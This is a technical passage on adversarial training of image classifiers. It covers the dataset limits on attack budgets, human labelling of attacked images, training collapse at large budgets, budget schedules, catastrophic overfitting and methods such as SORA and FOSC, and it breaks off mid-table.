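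A bound computed from a sample also tends to be too optimistic, since the best classifier for 4,000 particular images can be tailored to them. Under L∞, Bhagoji and colleagues found their classes so well separated that the bounds were of little interest. According to Yang and colleagues, who cite the optimal-transport work, the lowest achievable error is zero for typical budgets.

With L2 attacks on classes 3 and 7 of CIFAR-10 (cats and horses), adversarial training stopped converging above a budget of 1.5, three times the usual L2 budget. It converged up to 3.8 on MNIST and up to 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. Training therefore failed at the smallest budget on CIFAR-10, even though the two classes are most separated there and reducing every classifier to guessing would take a much larger budget than on the other two datasets. Bhagoji and colleagues suspect that many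 attacked images lie near the decision boundary at these budgets, which would make the problem hard to learn even where the data allow a solution.

When the distribution is known exactly, the limit can be calculated without a sample. Suppose each class is a round Gaussian cloud with standard deviation σ, the centres are a distance D apart, and the attacker has an L2 budget. Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, give the lowest robust error as

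$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{-D+2\varepsilon}{2\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. With D = 4 and σ = 1, the best classifier gets 2.3% of unaltered inputs wrong. A budget of 0.1 raises this only to 2.9%, a budget of 1 raises it to 16%, and at a budget of 2, half the distance between the centres, nothing beats guessing. The two clouds overlap, so their separation distance is zero and the first check would reject every budget, including the harmless 0.1.

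Under L∞, an attacker with budget ε can completely erase weak features. If the class centres are at +μ and −μ, these are the input values where the entry of μ is smaller than ε. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban, 2021) shows that the best robust classifier ignores the input once ε reaches the largest entry of μ. For small enough budgets, the paper bounds that classifier's loss of clean accuracy by a multiple of ε², so doubling a small budget should make the loss about four times as large in the worst case. Real networks lose far more clean accuracy than this suggests, but the analysis assumes Gaussian classes, and real images aren't Gaussian.

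### Why 0.5 leaves only guessing

MNIST digits are almost entirely black and white, so Shaeiri and colleagues modelled them with pixels that take only two values. Each class has its own pattern, and each pixel independently matches that pattern with a probability somewhat above one half. If black is 0 and white is 1, an attack that changes each pixel by less than 0.5 leaves every black pixel below the midpoint and every white pixel above it. A classifier can then undo the attack by rounding each pixel to its original value before choosing the best-fitting pattern. At 0.5, the attacker can turn every digit into the same grey square, so no classifier can tell them apart.

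In this model, the lowest possible robust error stays at its clean value up to a budget of 0.5, then jumps to the error of random guessing. Real digits have some grey pixels, but an attacker with a budget of 0.5 (127.5/255) can still turn any image entirely grey. With ten equally common classes, no classifier can have a true robust accuracy above 10% at that budget.

Shaeiri and colleagues trained an MNIST network at 0.5 anyway, and it appeared to classify 80% of attacked digits correctly. PGD with smaller steps and 1,000 iterations lowered this to 30%. Using the gradient itself instead of its sign, over 2,000 steps, lowered it to between 14% and 20%. Even this is too high, because an attacker could lower it further by turning every image grey. Any robust accuracy above the data limit means the attack is too weak. Their network trained at 0.4 still scored about 90% when they strengthened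 the attack.

### When the attack changes the right answer

Separation and the transport bound both assume that an attacked image keeps its original label. This assumption fails when the budget is large enough for an attacker to turn the image into one of a different class. If the network's prediction then stays the same, it is scored as robust even though it is wrong.

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues call this failure excessive invariance and test for it on MNIST. For each test digit, their program found the closest training image of a different class, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and moved the digit towards it as far as the budget permitted. One of the team also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the budget. Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of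 them unaltered. An alteration counted as a success if at least 70% of the people agreed on a label other than the original.

At a budget of 0.3, people gave a new label to 21% of the digits altered by the program and 26% of those altered by hand. At 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%. All the evaluators agreed on 98 of 100 unaltered digits. Since neither the program nor the human editor searched every possible alteration, the true shares are probably higher.

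So the usual MNIST budget, which passes the separation check, already lets an attacker change the right answer for at least a fifth of the digits. The two checks disagree because the dataset contains so few in-between digits. MNIST digits are centred, straightened and cleaned up, and Tramèr and colleagues point out that even an infinite supply of such digits might not include the ambiguous ones. The comparison is also different. A label-changing perturbation is a problem as soon as it fits within ε, while the separation check looks for real images within 2ε of each other. (Tramèr and colleagues write the size of the smallest such perturbation as ε*(x), which has nothing to do with the critical strength ε*.)

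Robust training made this failure worse. On the 0.3 examples that people had given a new label, an ordinary network gave that new label 33% of the time, while a network trained against PGD at 0.3 never did. Another network had a proven robust accuracy of 87% at 0.4. On the program's 0.4 examples, it kept the original label 96% of the time but matched people's labels on only about 60%. On the handmade examples, it matched them on 12%. The proof is valid, but it covers images for which the original label is no longer right.

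A network can do this because the cleaned-up data contain features that predict the label better than they should. The number of bright pixels, for example, is a fairly good clue that an MNIST digit is an 8 and remains useful under attacks of 0.4, although it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8. Training with rotated and shifted digits reduced the problem, but the networks' labels still matched people's less often than the undefended network's did.

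The evidence for CIFAR-10, a dataset of photographs, uses a more ordinary budget of 8/255. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, ran AutoAttack at this budget on a network with 73.71% robust accuracy, then collected the 2,629 attacked test images that the network misclassified. Three people and GPT-4 labelled each image and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people then labelled the unaltered versions.

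On average, the people correctly classified about 64% of the attacked images they labelled. Assuming they would have been right about the other 7,371, their average accuracy over the whole test set is 90.46%. GPT-4 got 44% of those labelled images right, or 85.31% over the whole set on the same assumption.

Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if two of the four labellers classified it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. They counted the remaining 727 images, about 7% of the test set, as invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the labellers made the same wrong choice, so the attack had apparently produced a recognisable object of another class. When they removed the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rose to 79.49% and estimated human accuracy rose to 96.46%.

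The study was small, and all three participants belonged to the research team. Some of the images were also hard to classify even without an attack. People did about 25% better on the unaltered versions, but still got more than a tenth of them wrong. This suggests that about a third of their errors on the attacked images would have happened anyway, and that the attack caused about 6 points of the 9.5-point shortfall. The shortfall could also be an underestimate, because the participants didn't see the 7,371 images that the network got right, some of which might have fooled them, and because the attack was designed to fool the network rather than a person. An attack aimed at human judgement, like Tramèr and colleagues', could find more images that fool people.

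Bartoldson and colleagues fitted scaling laws to the results of many training runs and found that these also level off near 90%. They take the agreement with the human figure as support for a real ceiling. But the human figure limits how much robustness is *useful*, and a network can score above it. The guaranteed MNIST network did so by keeping original labels that people no longer accepted. If a CIFAR-10 network scores 97% at 8/255, it may well have become excessively invariant.

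For larger budgets, Tramèr and colleagues cite Sharif and colleagues, who found that L∞ changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10. That is just under the 27/255 at which the closest pair of training images starts to conflict. A budget of 32/255 exceeds both values and is therefore hard to defend. When Shaeiri and colleagues trained a network at that budget, it correctly classified only 33% of unaltered images and 16% of attacked ones.

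This check needs human labellers. Tramèr and colleagues prove that a distance measure that always agrees with human judgement would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier. A practitioner can attack a few hundred test images at the intended budget, mix them with unaltered images, and ask several people from outside the project to label them all. A robust network is the best target, because attacks on ordinary networks tend to look like faint noise. The share of attacked images that people label differently from the dataset, minus the share of unaltered images they get wrong, gives a rough estimate of how much of the robust error no network should be trained to remove.

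### If the budget fails

The simplest response is to lower the budget until few images conflict and people rarely label an image differently after an attack. If a security requirement fixes the budget, this means telling whoever set it that part of the requirement can't be met. If only some images are close to another class, training can use a smaller budget for just those. Some losses, such as OA-AT, are designed for budgets at which some attacks change the correct label.

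Another option is to let the model abstain. In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) train a network to make less confident predictions as an input moves away from a real image, and then reject inputs on which its confidence is low.

Half of each training batch is unaltered and keeps its normal labels. For the other half, the attack looks for the change within the budget that gives some wrong class the highest probability. The network then learns from the attacked image with a softened label, which gives class k the probability

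$$\lambda\,\mathbf{1}[k=y]+\frac{1-\lambda}{K},\qquad \lambda=\left(1-\min\!\left(1,\frac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\varepsilon}\right)\right)^{\rho}$$

Here K is the number of classes, y is the true class and ρ sets how fast the confidence falls. With ten classes, a budget of 8/255 and ρ = 10, an unaltered image has a target of 100% for its true class. A change of 1/255 lowers this target to 34%, and a change of 4/255 lowers it to just over 10%, nearly the same as the target for each other class. At the full budget, the target is 10% for every class.

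Softened labels avoid the contradiction that conflicting images cause in standard adversarial training. Stutz and colleagues consider two points a distance ε apart with different labels. An attack can move each point onto the other, so standard adversarial training trains the model on both labels at both points. The model can then do no better than predict the more common class everywhere, which gets every unaltered example of the rarer class wrong. Making half the training examples unaltered doesn't help. With softened labels, the attacked copy that lands on a real point has a uniform label, so the real label determines which class the model predicts there, and the error on unaltered inputs falls to zero.

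Abstaining can't handle every attack in this example, though. If the attack turns one real point into the other, the network will be as confident about the result as it is about the real point, so no confidence threshold can reject one and keep the other. Abstaining works better when classes are between ε and 2ε apart, because attacks from both sides can then meet in a region that contains no real images, where the network can be unsure without rejecting any.

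Stutz and colleagues set the threshold so that the network rejects at most 1% of the unaltered images it would have classified correctly. They trained only on L∞ attacks and report better robustness than standard adversarial training against larger L∞ attacks and against attacks in other norms. Those results can't be compared directly with ordinary robust accuracy, because a rejected attack no longer counts as an error. An attacker can still stop the system from giving an answer, which might be acceptable in a photo organiser but not in a car. Attackers who knew about the detection step have broken many earlier detection methods, so anyone testing such a model needs attacks that try to make it confidently wrong. Stutz and colleagues used seven such attacks per threat model, with up to 50 random restarts and 5,000 iterations.

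### If the budget passes

On CIFAR-10, 8/255 passes the separation check by a wide margin, and the human study suggests a useful ceiling of roughly 90% on robust accuracy. If a network is stuck at 50%, the data itself is therefore mostly not the cause. The cause may be the training, the size of the network or the number of examples.

Even if the budget passes this check, a good classifier may be impossible to learn from the available data or may need a very large network. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* describes a family of problems in which a perfectly robust classifier always exists and a simple linear rule classifies every unaltered input correctly. Even so, every learning algorithm averages less than 51% robust accuracy across the family. The linear rule relies on a single feature, which an attack can flip. The robust features also determine the label, but they do so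 through a rule that differs from problem to problem and can't be learned from a limited sample. *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2023) proves that a fairly small network can robustly memorise well-separated training points, but that robustness on new inputs can, in the worst case, require a network whose size grows exponentially with the input dimension.

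Both results describe worst cases, and photographs are probably easier. But the results fit what Yang and colleagues found when they trained a CIFAR-10 network with standard adversarial training at a budget of 0.031. It classified about 93% of attacked training images correctly but only 44% of attacked test images. The network could fit the attacks but did poorly on new images, which points to sample size or overfitting.

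Robust accuracy on the training set is the next thing to check. If it is high and test accuracy is low, more data or stronger regularisation is worth trying. If both are low, the network may be too small, or the optimiser may be failing to find a solution that exists. Shaeiri and colleagues had the second problem on MNIST at 0.4, where training from random weights failed but training the same network on the same data succeeded when it started from weights already robust at 0.3.

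## Preventing collapse at large budgets

Training can fail even at a budget that passes every check on the data. In the worst case, the network predicts the same class for every image, so its robust accuracy on ten equally common classes is 10%. We can use a linear model to explain how this happens and calculate the budget at which it starts.

### The constant classifier

Suppose there are two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and the model computes a score w·x with no intercept. The logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes, is log(1 + exp(−y w·x)). An L∞ attack moves every input value by ε in whichever direction hurts, which lowers y w·x by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, ‖w‖₁. The adversarial loss, which Liu and colleagues also write down, is therefore

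$$L_\varepsilon(w)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\big(1+e^{-y\,w^\top x+\varepsilon\|w\|_1}\big)\Big]$$

With all weights at zero, the model gives both classes a probability of one half, and the loss is log 2, or about 0.693, whatever the attacker does. Training can escape this collapse only if some other weights give a lower loss under attack.

Write m for E[yx], the average of each input value multiplied by the label. The function log(1 + eᶻ) is convex, so its average is at least its value at the average of z:

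$$L_\varepsilon(w)\;\ge\;\log\big(1+e^{-w^\top m+\varepsilon\|w\|_1}\big)$$

The product w·m can't exceed ‖w‖₁ times the largest absolute entry of m. If ε is at least that entry, the exponent can't be negative, and no weights get the loss below log 2. If ε is smaller, put a tiny weight on the input value with the largest entry, with the matching sign. The loss then changes at a rate of (ε − |mⱼ|)/2 per unit of weight, which is negative, so zero is no longer the best choice. Zero weights are therefore optimal exactly when

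$$\varepsilon\;\ge\;\max_j\,\big|\mathbb{E}[y\,x_j]\big|$$

When the two classes are equally common, E[yxⱼ] is half the difference between the class averages of pixel j. Take three pixels:

| Pixel | Average in class +1 | Average in class −1 | E[yx] | Rate of change of the loss at ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.05 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.10 | +0.05 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.55 | −0.05 | +0.075 |

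At a budget of 0.2, a small weight on pixel 1 lowers the loss, while a weight on either of the others raises it. At 0.3, a weight on pixel 1 no longer lowers the loss either, so the optimal model gives every pixel zero weight. Adding an intercept would only make the model predict the more common class every time. For Gaussian classes centred at +μ and −μ, E[yx] is μ, so the optimal weights become zero at the same budget at which the best robust classifier in the model of Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues stops using its input.

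Training can collapse even when a useful robust model exists. Suppose the single input x equals 0.5y in 70% of examples and −0.5y in the other 30%, so E[yx] is 0.2. An attack of 0.25 can't change the sign of x, so a model that predicts y from the sign has a robust accuracy of 70%. But because 0.25 is above 0.2, training drives the weight to zero. Under this attack, a positive weight adds more loss on the 30% than it removes on the 70%.

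Liu and colleagues prove that a budget with this effect also exists for linear models with more classes. With K classes, the constant classifier has a loss of log K, or 2.303 for ten classes, so a training loss that hovers around 2.30 on CIFAR-10 or MNIST usually means that the network has learned nothing from the images.

### Why deep networks get stuck

The proof requires a convex loss, which deep networks don't have. But their weights do start near zero, because the usual initialisation schemes use small random values. When Liu and colleagues drew random weights for a CIFAR-10 network, the average loss was 2.3034 without an attack and 2.3071 with an attack at 8/255. The attack has almost no effect at this point because the network barely responds to its input. Once the network starts to use the image, an attacker can raise the loss by perturbing it.

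Liu and colleagues tracked the first 2,000 weight updates of a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 at several attack budgets. At small budgets, the gradients were large, the weights moved quickly away from their initial values, and the robust training error fell. At large budgets, the gradients were small and the weights stayed near their initial values for longer.

By the end of training the pattern had reversed. Over the last 2,000 updates, gradients in clean training were close to zero, as expected near a minimum. In adversarial training they stayed larger, increasing with the attack budget, and the weights were still fluctuating when training stopped.

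The explanation that Liu and colleagues offer is *gradient scattering*. A training step assumes that the gradient will be roughly the same a short distance away. In clean training with a smooth loss, this is true. In adversarial training, a tiny change in the weights can move the worst-case image from one end of its permitted range to the other, a distance of up to 2ε, and the gradient jumps with it. Their bound for two sets of weights is

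$$\|\nabla L_\varepsilon(\theta_1)-\nabla L_\varepsilon(\theta_2)\|\;\le\;L_{\theta\theta}\,\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|+2\varepsilon L_{\theta x}$$

Here L_θθ limits how fast the gradient changes with the weights, and L_θx limits how fast it changes with the input. The first term vanishes as the two sets of weights approach each other, but the second term, which is proportional to the budget, remains.

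A model with a single weight θ, an input x = 1 and a loss of log(1 + exp(θx)) illustrates the collapse. Under attack, the loss has a kink at θ = 0, where the gradient jumps. With a budget of 0.6, the slope is 0.2 just to the left of zero and 0.8 just to the right. With a budget of 1.2, the slopes are −0.1 and 1.1, so zero becomes the minimum and the kink traps the model there, as a constant classifier.

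Liu and colleagues tested whether jumping attacks are the cause in deep networks. They shifted a trained network's weights slightly in two opposite directions and compared the attacks generated against each shifted network. When the shifts were along a random direction, the attacks were almost the same and the robust error didn't change, but the attacks differed greatly and the robust error rose sharply when the shifts were along the direction in which the loss curves most.

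They also found that training with a larger budget ended in sharper minima, where the loss curves more steeply around the final weights. This is hard to reconcile with Feng and Paudice, who saw sharpness fall over the course of adversarial training. The two studies used different optimisers and learning rates, which may explain the disagreement. I wouldn't choose a remedy based on the sharpness result alone, but the slow start and unsettled end of training were observed directly.

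Training can also get stuck permanently. Most image networks use ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. A unit that outputs zero for every training image is dead, and adversarial training tends to favour dead units because an attack can't change their output. If every unit in a layer dies, the layers after it receive the same input for every image, and no gradient reaches the layers before it. Liu and colleagues saw this mostly in narrow networks at large budgets.

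### Raising the budget gradually

Since small budgets let the network leave its starting point quickly, Liu and colleagues begin training with no attack and raise the budget as training proceeds. Their linear schedule for epoch d of a training period of D epochs is

$$\varepsilon(d)=\min\!\Big(\varepsilon_{\text{target}},\;\varepsilon_{\max}\,\frac{d}{D}\Big)$$

For CIFAR-10, the target is 8/255 and ε_max is 16/255. In a 200-epoch run, the budget reaches 4/255 at epoch 50 and 8/255 at epoch 100, then stays there. A cosine version rises more slowly at first, to about 2.3/255 by epoch 50, and also reaches the target at epoch 100.

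The table gives their results as accuracies. Robust accuracy is the lowest across five attacks, including one that uses no gradients.

| Dataset, network and budget | Budget during training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet, 0.4 | Constant | 98.4% | 80.4% |
| MNIST, LeNet, 0.4 | Linear | 98.9% | 83.0% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG, 8/255 | Constant | 71.8% | 41.4% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG, 8/255 | Linear | 76.4% | 41.6% |
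| CIFAR-10, ResNet18, 8/255 | Constant | 81.4% | 42.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18, 8/255 | Linear | 81.5% | 44.3% |
| CIFAR-10, three ResNet18s, 8/255 | Constant | 79.0% | 49.0% |
| CIFAR-10, three ResNet18s, 8/255 | Linear | 79.7% | 49.3% |

The gains from the schedule are modest. On CIFAR-10 it added 1.6 points of robust accuracy for ResNet18 and almost none for VGG, although VGG's accuracy on clean images rose by nearly five points. The last two rows come from the full method, periodic adversarial scheduling, which resets the budget and the learning rate twice during training, saves a network at the end of each period and combines the predictions of the three saved networks. The full method raised robust accuracy by five to six points, whether the budget followed the schedule or stayed constant. Most of the improvement therefore comes from combining three networks, which triples the compute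 for each prediction.

The stronger argument for a schedule is reliability. On MNIST with a budget of 0.4, both schedules worked over a wider range of learning rates than a constant budget did. With very narrow versions of LeNet, training at a constant budget failed to converge, while the schedules still produced competitive networks. Warming up the learning rate instead of the budget didn't have the same effect, since training still sometimes failed to converge at the higher learning rates.

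### Starting from a robust network

Shaeiri and colleagues found that training failed at larger budgets when the budget was held constant. When they trained from random weights, the loss on attacked training images stopped falling at budgets above about 0.35 on MNIST and 16/255 on CIFAR-10. For MNIST at 0.4, they tried other optimisers, batch sizes from 16 to 10,000, different attack settings, another initialisation and a larger network, but none of these helped.

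One remedy that worked was to train the network at a smaller attack budget first and use the resulting weights as the starting point for a larger one. Five more epochs at the larger budget were enough. Starting from the weights of a network trained on clean data didn't work.

They also tried raising the budget continuously. On MNIST they added 0.01 per epoch, which takes 40 epochs to reach 0.4. These are their results on MNIST, with 200-step PGD as the attack:

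| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 0.3 | Robust accuracy at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 throughout | 98% | 91% | 15% |
| 0.3, then 0.4 | 98% | 94% | 90% |
| Raised from 0 to 0.4 | 98% | 95% | 91% |

And on CIFAR-10:

| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Robust accuracy at 16/255 | Robust accuracy at 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 throughout | 87% | 53% | 18% | 1% |
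| 8/255, then 16/255 | 75% | 56% | 32% | 10% |
| 8/255, then 32/255 | 33% | 28% | 24% | 16% |

On MNIST, the larger budget did not reduce clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, moving to 16/255 lowered it by 12 points, and the network trained for 32/255 is barely usable. The first row of each table is easy to beat, as Shaeiri and colleagues acknowledge, because a network trained at one budget should not be expected to withstand a larger one.

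The MNIST results also have better support. Shaeiri and colleagues tested those networks with attacks that use no gradients, attacks copied from another network, and 100 million random perturbations per image, and none did better than PGD. They tested the CIFAR-10 networks with PGD only, reasoning that the scores were already low, but a stronger attack could lower them further.

The adversarial loss along a straight line from the initial weights to the final ones shows why the starting point matters. Starting from random weights, the loss fell smoothly along the line at small budgets, but at larger budgets it had a hump that gradient descent would have to climb. Starting from weights already robust at 0.3, the loss at 0.4 was close to convex. The loss at 0.3 also stayed low along the line, so the network moved only among weights already robust at that budget. That probably explains why five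 epochs were enough.

The claim that random weights can't work at 0.4 is too strong, however. Liu and colleagues trained LeNet from random weights at a constant 0.4 and reached the 80.4% in the table above. Both groups used Adam, but Liu and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0001, while the lowest rate Shaeiri and colleagues report is 0.001. Liu and colleagues also trained for 100 epochs instead of 30 and took smaller attack steps. If the loss is stuck, a tenfold lower learning rate is therefore worth trying before anything more elaborate.

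Gradual budgets are less dependable on CIFAR-10. Shaeiri and colleagues tried linear and exponential schedules, but the networks either had poor robust accuracy or overfitted. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2022) used a schedule successfully at 16/255 as part of OA-AT, a method that also changes the loss. OA-AT holds the budget at 4/255 for the first quarter of training, because a fixed budget builds robustness faster early on, and then raises it steadily to 16/255 in the last epoch. The learning rate falls over the same period, so the network's updates are smallest when the attacks are strongest.

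### Checking that optimisation is at fault

Certified training is an independent way to check whether a good network exists at a budget where ordinary training fails. One form, interval bound propagation, replaces each pixel with the range of values an attacker could give it and passes those ranges through the network.

At a budget of 0.4, a black MNIST pixel can take any value from 0 to 0.4, and a white one any value from 0.6 to 1. A unit that subtracts the black pixel from the white one has an output between 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and 1 − 0 = 1. Repeating this layer by layer gives a range for each class score. If the lowest possible score of the true class is above the highest possible score of every other class, no attack within the budget can succeed. Training lowers the loss for the worst scores in those ranges, without searching for an attack.

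The ranges are usually wider than anything a real attack could achieve, so the resulting guarantee is a lower bound. The MNIST network that Tramèr and colleagues tested, which had a proven robust accuracy of 87% at 0.4, was trained with a method from this family. Weights that resist attacks of 0.4 on most test digits therefore exist, and training has failed to find them if the loss is stuck at 2.30.

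The proof applies to one particular network, and a smaller one might lack the capacity. Shaeiri and colleagues show that their own network has enough, since the same architecture failed from random weights but reached 90% from better initial weights. Certified training isn't an obvious replacement for PGD. Liu and colleagues note that such methods can be slow, unstable or limited to certain architectures, and that they lower clean accuracy considerably.

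### When training works and the network gets worse

A larger budget may not be worth using even if the training loss falls. Addepalli and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with four methods at 8/255 and again at 16/255. AWP is TRADES with an extra step that perturbs the weights, and FAT stops each attack early. GAMA is a strong 100-step gradient attack, and Square is a random search that uses no gradients.

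| Method | Training budget | Clean accuracy | GAMA at 8/255 | GAMA at 16/255 | Square at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 8/255 | 81.12% | 49.03% | 15.77% | 26.47% |
| PGD | 16/255 | 64.93% | 46.66% | 26.73% | 32.25% |
| FAT | 8/255 | 84.36% | 48.41% | 15.18% | 25.07% |
| FAT | 16/255 | 75.27% | 47.68% | 22.93% | 29.47% |
| TRADES | 8/255 | 80.53% | 49.63% | 19.27% | 27.82% |
| TRADES | 16/255 | 75.30% | 35.64% | 10.10% | 18.87% |
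| AWP | 8/255 | 80.47% | 50.06% | 19.66% | 28.51% |
| AWP | 16/255 | 71.63% | 40.85% | 15.92% | 24.16% |

PGD training at 16/255 raised robust accuracy at that budget by 11 points but lowered clean accuracy by 16. FAT raised robust accuracy by about 8 points and lowered clean accuracy by 9.

TRADES got worse on every measure when the training budget doubled from 8/255 to 16/255. The network trained at 16/255 withstood GAMA at 16/255 on 10.1% of test images, against 19.3% for the network trained at 8/255. The drop was the same under the Square attack, so the result doesn't depend on one attack. Clean accuracy fell by a tolerable five points, so checking it alone would have missed the loss of robustness.

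Addepalli and colleagues attribute the loss of clean accuracy to conflicting labels. At 16/255, an attack can make a photograph of a frog look partly like a deer, but the network is still trained to classify it as a frog. This explains PGD's loss of clean accuracy, but not why TRADES also loses robustness. One possible contributor is the TRADES attack, which searches for the image that changes the prediction most and ignores the label. Addepalli and colleagues found this kind of attack weaker than one that maximises cross-entropy, and their own method did worse when they used the weaker kind to perturb the weights. A weak training attack might matter more at a large budget, though they didn't test that explanation on plain TRADES.

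They also retested the warm start of Shaeiri and colleagues with stronger attacks, tuning each method to a clean accuracy of around 80% for a fair comparison. Under GAMA at 16/255, PGD training scored 17.8% with the warm start and 18.2% without it, while AWP scored 20.0% with it and 19.7% without. A warm start can get training going where it would otherwise stall, but there is little sign that it helps where training already works. However, the 80% target limits the method, since the network of Shaeiri and colleagues reached its robustness at 16/255 with a clean accuracy below 80%.

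### Catastrophic overfitting

Catastrophic overfitting is a sudden loss of resistance to PGD during single-step training, often within a single epoch. Clean accuracy holds steady, and accuracy under FGSM often rises, sometimes above clean accuracy. A developer who monitors only accuracy under the training attack would therefore think training was going unusually well.

Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, trace this collapse to attacks that always have the same size. FGSM with a budget of 8/255 moves every image by 8 levels, so the network can lower its loss by classifying those points correctly without doing the same for the points in between. When they tested a collapsed network with FGSM steps of different sizes, its accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 and was high again at 6/255. They call this epsilon overfitting. PGD finds the misclassified points in between because it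 takes smaller steps.

Larger budgets make this more likely because the loss is less linear over a longer distance. The cures either keep the loss surface close to linear or vary the attack so that the network can't learn its exact landing point:

- GradAlign, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed in 2020, adds a penalty when the gradient at an image and the gradient at a nearby point within the budget disagree in direction. It targets the cause directly, but it needs extra backward passes.
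- N-FGSM, from de Jorge and colleagues in 2022, adds stronger random noise before the FGSM step and doesn't clip the result back to the budget. With noise of up to 16 levels and a step of 8, for instance, a colour value could move by as much as 24 levels in training. It takes hardly any more compute than FGSM.
- SORA itself adjusts the step size to the shape of the loss surface and gives each colour value a different random step.

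SORA estimates how linear the surface is by comparing the gradient before the attack step with the gradient after it. The estimate v is close to 1 when the two match, and it falls when the surface bends. The maximum step for the next batch is

$$\alpha^*=\min\!\Big(2\varepsilon,\;\frac{0.02}{1-v}\Big)$$

and each colour value takes a random step between zero and α*. At a budget of 8/255, the maximum step is 16/255 as long as v is above about 0.68. If v drops to zero, the maximum falls to about 5/255. Training already computes nearly everything this requires, so the adjustment is almost free.

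The same gradient comparison gives early warning of collapse, which is useful because most single-step methods can't recover once it has happened. Teymourian and colleagues measured the angle between the two gradients during FGSM training on CIFAR-10. Their measure began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated. GradAlign's measure fell at the same time but takes more compute.

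The methods were compared at an attack budget of 8/255 with the same kind of network, a PreActResNet-18, on ImageNet-100 (a hundred ImageNet classes) and PathMNIST (medical images of tissue). Robust accuracy was measured against AutoAttack.

| Method | PathMNIST, clean | PathMNIST, robust | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.5% | 0.4% | 16.0% | 0.0% |
| N-FGSM | 74.9% | 1.9% | 49.4% | 15.5% |
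| SORA | 84.9% | 35.5% | 57.3% | 18.6% |

N-FGSM avoided the collapse on ImageNet-100 but not on PathMNIST. Each method used one set of hyperparameters throughout, which favours a method designed to adjust itself. Teymourian and colleagues tried retuning the earlier methods for PathMNIST, but either found no setting that worked or found one that did much worse on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, SORA used the maximum step for almost the whole run, so its adaptive part had little effect.

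Multi-step training makes this failure much less likely, but PGD with large steps can have a similar weakness. The false 80% accuracy that Shaeiri and colleagues first measured on MNIST at a budget of 0.5 came from training against PGD with steps of 0.05. When they trained with 200 steps of 0.005 instead, the final training loss doubled from 0.6 to 1.2, and accuracy under that finer attack was 30%. Similarly, FGSM training from random weights at a budget of 0.4 seemed to succeed on MNIST, but only because training had masked the gradients that the attack relies on.

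### Symptoms and first remedies

Most of these failures are visible in the curves of clean accuracy, training loss under attack, and robust accuracy on held-out images under both the training attack and a finer PGD attack.

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss stays near log K (2.30 for ten classes) and the network predicts one class | Training hasn't left the constant classifier | Cut the learning rate tenfold, then raise the budget gradually or start from a network trained at a smaller budget |
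| The same, and one layer outputs zero for every image | A dead layer | Restart with a gradual budget; widen the network if it is small |
| Some runs converge and others diverge | The learning rate is too high for the budget | Raise the budget gradually and lower the learning rate |
| Training loss jumps as a gradual budget passes some value | The network can't follow the attack any further | Go back to the last budget before the jump and check the data limits |
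| Clean accuracy falls steeply while robust accuracy at the target rises | Attacked images conflict with their labels, or the loss puts too little weight on clean images | Compare with a network trained at a smaller budget before accepting the trade |
| Robust accuracy at the target is lower than after training at a smaller budget | The loss or its attack doesn't suit the larger budget, as with TRADES at 16/255 | Train at the smaller budget, or switch to PGD training |
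| FGSM accuracy shoots up while PGD accuracy falls towards zero | Catastrophic overfitting | Return to a checkpoint from before the drop and use N-FGSM, SORA or several attack steps |
| Robust accuracy is high under the training attack and much lower with smaller, more numerous steps | The training attack is too coarse | Retrain with smaller steps and more of them |
| Robust test accuracy falls slowly late in training while robust training accuracy rises | Robust overfitting | Keep the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy on held-out images |

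## Choosing the strength of each training attack

Gradually raising ε weakens every early attack by the same amount. Other methods keep the nominal budget but weaken individual attacks, either early in training or on the images that are hardest for the network. These methods change only the inner maximisation, so most need just a few extra lines in existing PGD code.

### Measuring how far an attack has got

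The loss is a poor measure of how thorough an attack is, because some images have a high loss after a feeble attack and others a low loss after a strong one. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, instead estimate how much the attack still has to gain. Their first-order stationary condition, or FOSC, is

$$c(x^k)=\max_{\|x-x^0\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big\langle x-x^k,\,g\big\rangle=\varepsilon\|g\|_1-\big\langle x^k-x^0,\,g\big\rangle$$

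where x⁰ is the unaltered image, xᵏ is the image after k attack steps and g is the gradient of the loss at xᵏ. The angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. FOSC is the extra loss the attack would gain by moving to the best point in the budget, if the loss kept its current slope all the way there.

Each colour value contributes its slope times the distance it could still usefully move. Here are three values under a budget of 8 levels:

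| Colour value | Change in loss per level | Shift so far | Useful distance left | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.020 | +8 | 0 | 0 |
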